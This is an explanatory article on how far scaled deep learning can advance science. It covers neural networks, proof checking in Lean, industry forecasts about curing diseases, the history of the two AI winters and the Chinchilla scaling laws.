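# How far scaled deep learning can go in science: forecasts, objections and the record of AI winters

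## What is being forecast, and what are scaled, symbolic and hybrid systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as recognizing a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Most of the leading systems today use deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their parameters on data. Some of the companies that build these systems forecast that larger networks, running on more computing power, will soon solve hard scientific problems better than people can and will help to cure most diseases within about a decade. Critics answer that current methods will not achieve this, or that the speed of work in laboratories and hospitals will limit progress however capable the software becomes. They add that AI researchers have twice promised too much and then lost their funding. An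 AI winter is a period of several years when AI funding and interest fall sharply after disappointed expectations.

### Neural networks and what it means to scale them

A neural network is, at bottom, a very long piece of arithmetic. Numbers go in, for instance the brightness of each dot in a photograph or codes that stand for words, and pass through layers of simple units that engineers call neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum to the next layer, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. With two inputs the calculation is

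output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b the constant. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the weights 2 and −1, and the constant 0, the output is 2. Change the second weight to −2 and the output falls to 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

A neural network's parameters are set through training rather than by hand. Developers start with random values, run an example through the network and measure how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher value would have made the error larger or smaller, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network gives good answers on examples that weren't used in training. The network also learns what each layer detects, without the programmer deciding it. The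 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces.

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The right answer in each training example is the next piece of the document, so almost any writing can be used for training. Developers call this stage pre-training. They usually follow it with post-training, in which they reward the model for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for outputs that a program can confirm are correct.

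To scale a model is to improve it by using more parameters, more data and more computing power. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the perceptron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s had about 1,000 neurons, and AlexNet had 650,000. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. According to an OpenAI analysis, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months in the years that followed. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, pre-training a leading model took tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

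Developers can also use computing power after training, while a model works on a question. This is called test-time compute. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube". A model that could write out intermediate steps considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. They also report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, and less from model size alone. A claim that scaling has or has not stalled therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which kind of computing power it refers to.

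### Rules, hybrids and proof checkers

In symbolic AI, people write down what they know as explicit facts and rules, and a program applies the rules by logic. Suppose a program holds two facts, that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that a certain patient is allergic to penicillins. It also holds a rule that a patient who is allergic to a class of drugs should not take any drug in that class. From these, the program derives that this patient should not take amoxicillin. Anyone can read the steps, and the conclusion is as reliable as the facts and the rule. But if nobody has entered the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the program derives nothing. A doctor who types in the brand name Amoxil also gets no warning unless someone has entered the fact that Amoxil is amoxicillin.

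Programs of this kind, called expert systems, did real scientific work early on. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, used chemists' rules of thumb to infer the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which weighs the fragments of a broken-up molecule. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes* to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, writes that extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive and that the systems could not handle unusual cases. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to overcome the shortage of rules through persistence. His Cyc project, which set out in 1984 to encode common sense, had 24.5 million rules by 2017, and IEEE Spectrum still judged it nowhere near general intelligence.

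A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with symbolic components. For example, OpenAI's robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube used a conventional algorithm to work out which faces to turn and neural networks to handle vision and finger movements. The case for combining the two approaches is that they have different weaknesses. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that nobody can supply a symbolic system with all relevant scientific knowledge by hand, and that a purely neural system cannot guarantee that its conclusions follow logically. King has a stake in this argument, having built Adam, a robot that represented hypotheses about yeast genes in logic and ran its own experiments to choose among them. The argument does not depend on Adam, though, and its clearest illustration now comes from mathematics.

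Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or a language model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes this design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Because the kernel does the checking, a proof can come from any source, even a model that is wrong most of the time. For example, Lean accepts a one-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2, but if asked to confirm that 1 ≠ 1, it reports that the proposition is false.

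*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone had in mind. For example, someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might accidentally define "prime" so that every odd number counts. The theorem is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, "which is not interesting".

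Within those limits, Lean is an automatic checker, a program that quickly and cheaply determines whether a proposed answer is correct. There is no comparable way to check whether a drug works in people.

### The stages of scientific work

Scientific research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis that might answer it, testing the hypothesis by experiment, calculation or proof, and interpreting the result. If the result holds up and has a use, somebody then has to turn it into a cure or a product. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes nearly the same stages but ends with publication. Researchers constantly return to earlier stages, but the stages are distinct enough that a machine can be superhuman at one and poor at the next.

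King thinks machines are already better than people at searching huge bodies of information and keeping track of many hypotheses at once, while people are still better at telling which questions are important and not merely tractable. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which no human team could match. But people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

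A language model can fit equations to the data it has and still choose poorly what to measure next. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, tried to find an invented law of nature. The law was a smooth curve with one narrow peak, which covered 7 percent of the range of one variable, and the starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the model could propose equations and had to pick two new points to measure. Random picks would have put at least one point in the peak region in 82 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. GPT-6.1-Sol in particular fitted smooth curves to the early data and then kept measuring where the best of those curves disagreed. They hardly ever disagreed at the peak, because none of them had one.

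Interpretation went much better. In a larger set of 64 trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the complete law all ten times that it measured three or more positions across the peak. That score probably overstates its ability, since a model that takes a third measurement there has usually already detected the peak. Cang also tested only one artificial problem and did not let either model run code. Even so, it is strange that a system that can write the right equation from the data did worse than chance at choosing where to measure.

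Uneven ability matters because the stages depend on one another. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step of a process, and it limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a project takes two years to find a hypothesis and eight to test it, a machine that found the hypothesis instantly would shorten the project by a fifth. A more capable machine would save more time only if it also made the tests shorter or fewer. Manyika expects the bottleneck of discovery to move from producing ideas to verifying them.

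### Three forecasts in one

Public predictions about AI and science tend to combine three claims: that models will keep improving, that they will make discoveries, and that the discoveries will quickly change medicine and technology. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) includes a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that mentions a scientific goal, "the discovery of all of physics", in the same sentence as an engineering project, a space colony.

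In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought that "powerful AI" might come as early as 2026, but set the date aside and assumed its arrival in order to forecast what would follow. This is a large assumption, because the system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Given such a system, Amodei guessed that major discoveries in biology would come at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. The essay also describes what would hold the system back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and the law restricts experiments on people. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not all of them. Much of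 this was missing in November 2026, when Amodei told investors, in a video reported in the Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, that several major diseases would be gone in less than a decade, whereas the essay had counted its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI.

Each claim could be wrong even if the others are right, so people who reject one may accept the next. Manyika reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who once advocated scaling, now argues that it is running into diminishing returns and that the field needs a new paradigm. He is objecting to one way of improving models, which is no reason to think they will stop improving. The drug-industry critics in NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* object instead that a molecule found faster must still go through trials.

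The whole forecast is right only if each of its claims is, so a reader has to multiply their probabilities. A reader might give a 90 percent chance that models keep improving, a 70 percent chance that improved models make major discoveries, and a 40 percent chance that such discoveries change medicine quickly. The chance of all three is then about 25 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but a reader who is nearly sure of the first claim can still reasonably bet against the whole forecast.

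Software security is an early example of how discoveries can increase faster than their consequences. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) documents a sharp rise between 2025 and 2026 in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Most of the additional reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, are marked as involving AI, but in the large general databases only a small share of the rise is credited to AI. The lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly. Some of that gap may exist because defenders repaired the flaws in time, which would itself be a consequence of finding them.

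## What was promised before the two AI winters, and why did funding fall?

Critics who cite the AI winters argue that funding stopped because researchers promised too much and their results disappointed funders. Documents from the time support this only in part. One of the most famous promises may be a journalist's invention, several cuts had other causes, and neural networks, which most funders gave up on around 1970, are now the basis of most leading systems.

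### The early predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions that people still quote against the field. Herbert Simon read the paper at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

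This confidence rested on a handful of programs. The extracts in the Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describe one program that had learned to tell an O from an A, one that found proofs of mathematical theorems, one that played fair checkers and several that knew the rudiments of chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were still very few. But he and Newell thought that such programs solved problems as people do, by rules of thumb, and that the approach would also work for problems nobody can state exactly, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. The chess prediction came true in 1997, forty years after the speech, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using vastly more powerful machines than those of 1957.

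The mathematician I. J. Good made the forecast that most resembles today's. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989 (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). He expected this machine to design a better one, after which people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. In 1962 he put the date at 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

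Other famous quotations are weaker evidence of what researchers promised once read in context. Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Histories often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and notes that the same passage lists jobs people would keep, including rough manual work and services that depend on meeting face to face. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, attributed a much bolder forecast to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied making it. The article is unreliable. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes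 its robot as nearly ready to roam the moon for months, although by one historian's account the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Most researchers were more cautious. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

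### Machine translation

The first large cut followed a much narrower promise, that computers could translate languages. For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had paid for research on computer translation, mostly from Russian. In 1964 an advisory committee usually known as ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, began to examine what they were getting for the money.

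The committee's choice of test did much to determine the outcome. *Language and Machines*, its 1966 report for the National Academy of Sciences, gives two possible reasons for an agency to support such work: the research might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need soon. The committee decided that practical aims had motivated most of the spending and judged machine translation by those aims.

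According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. A document took 109 days through the Air Force's machine system, largely because people had to correct the output, and at least 65 days through outside contractors. Readers took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation. The committee calculated from this that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

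Hutchins agrees that the translations were bad but criticizes how the committee handled the evidence. It compared general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration designed for a small set of chosen sentences. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same, yet the report's main text quotes at length a translator who disliked it. The committee also said that the government had spent $20 million, but that total included computer equipment, loosely related linguistics and the cost of the committee itself. Hutchins thinks the figure for American research on translation was closer to $12 million to $13 million.

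Federal funding for machine translation then almost disappeared for about twenty years. In *Machine Translation Resurrected*, Lehmann recalls an abrupt end, after which NSF ignored the field until 1985. This is the clearest of these episodes in which a cut followed a bad evaluation, but the decline had started before the evaluation. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's ended in 1964. The Georgetown University group, whose system the committee criticized by name, had received no funding since 1963. Lehmann's project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

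Pierce, whose committee had just ended the translation boom, still wanted research on language by computer to continue. He asked NSF to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it, at four or five centers. In an early argument for scale, he said that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appeared only with large grammars, large dictionaries and large bodies of text.

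### Perceptrons, speech and the Pentagon

The case against neural networks was mathematical. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks cannot do. The easiest example is a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The unit answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and otherwise no. Its weights would have to meet four conditions:

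- neither input is 1, so the answer is no: b ≤ 0
- only x₁ is 1, so the answer is yes: w₁ + b > 0
- only x₂ is 1, so the answer is yes: w₂ + b > 0
- both inputs are 1, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so it is also greater than zero, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore cannot succeed, because no weights meet all the conditions.

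A second layer removes the difficulty. Let one unit compute p = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and another compute q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Then p − 2q equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The proof therefore ruled out only one kind of network. But researchers had no good way to train several layers, and their computers were too slow to do it. Muehlhauser quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that funding for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing.

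Funding for speech recognition fell a few years later. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid several centers to work on understanding continuous speech from 1970 to 1975, then cut back sharply. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference discussion in which a questioner said that people had regarded the program as a failure. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA said instead that people at the agency had sacrificed speech research for new projects, while most of the AI program stayed intact. His account is weak evidence, because he was not at DARPA at the time and had good reason to reassure an audience that depended on its funding, but it fits what others remember of the decade.

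Congress had meanwhile passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA to favor research that served military missions over basic research. Basic work on AI would therefore have suffered whatever researchers had promised. Even so, the AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, found its AI laboratory growing explosively. In the United States, the first winter was severe for translation, neural networks and speech, and mild or absent in other areas of AI.

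### The Lighthill report

The break was sharper in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. It published his assessment with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

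Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. A was advanced automation, which covered programs for practical jobs such as reading type, translating or working out the structure of a chemical. C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. B, for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines and programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table of colored blocks, without doing anything useful. Lighthill found some respectable achievements in automation and brain modeling, though fewer than people had hoped, and was "wholly discouraging" about general-purpose programs in the bridge category. Lighthill argued that without the bridge, AI was not really one field, and its useful parts would move into engineering and biology.

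Lighthill named one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. A program that examines every group of three facts has 161,700 groups to get through if it holds 100 facts, and about 166 million if it holds 1,000. Searching for a sequence of steps, as in a proof or a game, is worse. Suppose there are ten possible moves at each step and the computer checks a million sequences a second:

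| Steps in the solution | Sequences to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

If each extra step in a search multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. So a program that works on a table of blocks may be useless in a kitchen, and its success with the blocks is poor evidence that faster computers will make it work there.

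Knowledge helps far more than speed. If a good rule of thumb discards eight of the ten moves at every step, only 32,768 sequences of 15 steps remain, and the same computer checks them all in about a thirtieth of a second. Lighthill accepted this and used it to criticize the field. The best chess programs of 1972 played at the level of an experienced club amateur, and they judged positions by a formula that people had worked out. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence was human and that the computer contributed speed and reliability. DENDRAL, the chemistry program, had done well because its developers had put so much detailed chemistry into it.

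Lighthill assumed that the knowledge has to come from people, which is the weak point in his argument. He reported that nobody at the time thought learning programs could be applied to chess, and that recognizing handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach". According to IEEE Spectrum, Yann LeCun went to Bell Laboratories in 1988, where he and Yoshua Bengio used neural networks to recognize characters, and American banks soon adopted the technique for processing checks. A network that learns from examples can acquire rules of thumb that nobody wrote down. Lighthill's arithmetic still holds for blind search, but it is no reason to think that a machine can't learn where to look.

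Critics at the time attacked other parts of Lighthill's survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the bridge category was really basic research with its own aim, to find general principles of intelligent behavior, and that automation and brain modeling could hardly flourish without it. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Lighthill was too impatient (McCarthy, 1990). In a televised debate, McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy notes that other specialists in fluids carried on and made considerable advances.

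British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's survey. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and doubts that the survey was as independent as it seemed. The council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. He had also believed throughout his long career that the best research stays close to practical problems, a standard the bridge category could hardly have met. The survey's diagram was not original either, since Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, had drawn the field in 1964 as two clusters with a doubtful bridge between them.

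Money and personalities also played a part. Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. Agar also quotes a 1982 letter in which Lighthill is pleased that the report had allowed Edinburgh to reorganize, with AI work going well there "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The field's inflated predictions did matter, because Lighthill cites them, including letters from respected scientists who in 1972 still thought a machine with all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s. But more modest predictions seem unlikely to have won him over.

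### Expert systems

Lighthill had observed that programs succeeded when they held detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. In the 1980s companies built an industry on much the same observation.

An expert system uses a program called an inference engine, which repeatedly picks a rule whose conditions fit the facts of the case, carries out the rule's action, and updates the facts. In a system that checks computer orders, for example, if a customer orders a disk drive without a controller, one rule adds the controller. Another rule assigns it a free slot in the cabinet or, if every slot is full, a third rule adds a second cabinet. The order is ready when no more rules apply.

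Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used a system of this kind called R1 and later XCON. By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and estimated that they saved $10 million a year. That averages about $100,000 each, a 400th of what XCON saved. XCON's task suited rules unusually well because DEC had designed the parts and knew exactly which ones fitted together. A firm that bought an expert system hoping for similar savings was likely to be disappointed even if the system worked.

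These systems were also expensive to maintain. Each new product makes some old rules wrong, and a new rule can interfere with existing ones. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and a set of 10,000 has nearly 50 million. Engineers don't check every pair, but someone who understands both the program and the subject has to know which ones matter. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University warned in 1984 that this kind of analysis is hard to teach. Given the same tools, some people built extremely interesting systems and others could not, and Chandrasekaran expected AI to be blamed for the failures.

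The AI industry nevertheless grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks people in this period were excited about useful programs for narrow jobs, and seldom about machines with general intelligence. If so, the second boom rested on a more modest promise than the first.

### How the "AI winter" got its name

Chandrasekaran was speaking at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, on the panel that made the phrase "AI winter" famous. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, described a worst case that some colleagues already called "AI winter", though he did not think it likely. In his scenario, five years later DARPA's Strategic Computing program would have collapsed because its autonomous vehicles would not drive, the Japanese government would have given up on computing, and every startup would have failed. Nobody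 would be able to get money for AI, and researchers would be hurriedly renaming their projects.

In the transcript from McDermott and colleagues, Marvin Minsky is not on the panel, and Roger Schank calls the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The popular version in Wikipedia's *AI winter* is wrong on these points. It has both men giving the warning and describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Schank was afraid of big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had perhaps read one book on the subject. When the groups failed to deliver, he expected the companies' presidents to complain about AI to officials at the level of the secretary of defense. Schank also admitted to some overpromising. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that the problems were very hard, and he had replied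 that he could probably solve them in ten years, but he had not.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built R1, doubted that disappointment leads to cuts. He thought that a customer who gets something useful, though less than he hoped for, becomes better informed and keeps buying. When someone in the audience asked which other systems were succeeding in daily use, he named several but could not say how much money most of them saved. Ohlander expected a shakeout among the companies but thought that government funding would continue and probably grow. He saw no chance of another cut like the one in speech research.

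### The second winter

The shakeout began with hardware in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Several companies had sold these computers, which were built specially to run Lisp, a language for handling symbols that many AI programmers used. According to IEEE Spectrum, expert systems as a whole fell because they needed special hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers. This explains why a maker of Lisp machines would go bankrupt better than it explains why people would give up on rule-based programs, because a program can be moved to a cheaper computer. Customers would have preferred the cheaper computer even if expert systems had done everything their sellers claimed.

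The governments' programs faded more slowly. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would use many processors at once for logical inference. It cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million, and Japan quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. The project's effect on other countries was larger than its results. American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain's Alvey program restored much of the funding cut after Lighthill's survey. Fear of Japan was enough to prompt both responses without new evidence that the technology would work.

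Strategic Computing began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted military applications from it, such as self-driving vehicles and machines that understood continuous speech, a problem the agency had dropped in the 1970s. In 1988, four years after Ohlander's assurance, DARPA stopped new spending on AI under the program. McDermott's worst case had partly come true, slightly earlier than in his scenario. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls that from 1993 to 1995 the boom was over, some of its expectations had not been met, and people in the field were still worried about a winter.

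### Did broken promises cause the cuts?

The researchers who made the most extravagant promises did not suffer the worst cuts. Minsky's university had a booming laboratory in 1974, seven years after Simon's ten-year predictions had expired and, on the most generous count, three years before the generation Minsky had allowed for his own prediction was half over. Machine translation, which had promised one practical product, lost nearly all its funding. The difference seems to be that sponsors could check translation by pricing it per thousand words, timing its delivery and asking a reader whether it made sense. They had no such test for Minsky's "substantially solved". Two cases are not many, but they suggest that missing a target the sponsor can measure endangers a budget more than making a grand prediction.

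Funding depended as much on need as on performance. ALPAC said that there was no emergency in translation and that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. In 1972 the British government saw no need for robots that stacked blocks. Ten years later, with Japan as a rival, it funded AI again, although no one had solved the combinatorial explosion. The Mansfield Amendment and cheap desktop computers also hurt the field, and would have done so even if researchers had kept more of their promises. Overpromising probably made the cuts deeper and easier to defend, and in Britain it gave a skeptical reviewer some of his best material. But the record does not show that it was enough by itself to cause the cuts in any of these cases.

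The loss of funding was also a poor guide to which methods would work. Neural networks were out of favor for most of the period between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet's victory in 2012. During those years, researchers learned to train networks with several layers, the web supplied the data, and chips designed for video games supplied the computing power. The cheap computers that contributed to the decline of expert systems were an early part of this growth in computing power. Web browsers can now use deep learning to translate between dozens of languages, which is roughly what ALPAC had seen no prospect of achieving. Pierce had complained that small experiments on language made the problem look easier than it was, whereas small experiments with neural networks made a method that needed greater scale look hopeless.

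## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Developers can seldom afford to repeat a full-size training run, so they train many small models, measure how the error falls as the models grow, and fit the formula to those measurements. They then use it to extrapolate to larger models.

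### How developers measure a language model's error

Developers call this error the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and developers look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0, so a lower loss is better.

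Some developers quote perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

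L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The team estimated the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 from its data.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited training text. It is above zero because even a perfect model can't always be certain of the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow. Ten times as many parameters cut A/N^a to a little under half, and ten times as many tokens cut B/D^b to a little over half.

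Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs 100 times the computation. The table applies this formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two hypothetical larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
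|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the second by 0.06, each roughly halving the remaining distance to E, the lowest loss the formula allows. The formula thus predicts steady improvement that requires steeply rising amounts of computing power, so both optimists and pessimists can cite it accurately.

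The formula's first serious test was a comparison of two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The team had extrapolated correctly to a model about four times larger than any used to fit the formula.

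DeepMind's constants have held up less well than its advice. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, fitted the formula again without DeepMind's data, using 240 data points recovered from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as members of the original team confirmed, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's own advice, while the new ones imply about 20.

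With Epoch AI's constants, the hundredfold enlargement of Chinchilla lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.12 under the original constants. The original prediction of 1.81 is slightly below Epoch AI's value for E, the limit below which scaling cannot reduce the loss. Since the standard error on that value is 0.03, the conflict may be due to chance error in the fit, but it is a good reason not to rely on the second decimal place of a prediction so far beyond the data.

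Later work follows the same pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reanalyzes the original experiments under various changes and confirms the advice on proportions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that different choices about training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that extrapolates more accurately in most of its tests. The ratio of 20 to 1 is only meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company with millions of users may do better with a smaller model trained on more text, because a smaller model costs less every time somebody uses it.

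### What developers have added since 2022

The formula covers only pre-training, and much of the progress since 2022 has come from other methods. One is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. In mathematics, the model may write dozens of solutions to a problem with a known answer, and training then strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, explains that this is necessary because pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does not specify how to solve a long problem or how much computing power to use on it. A model that has learned to work through problems can also make better use of test-time compute.

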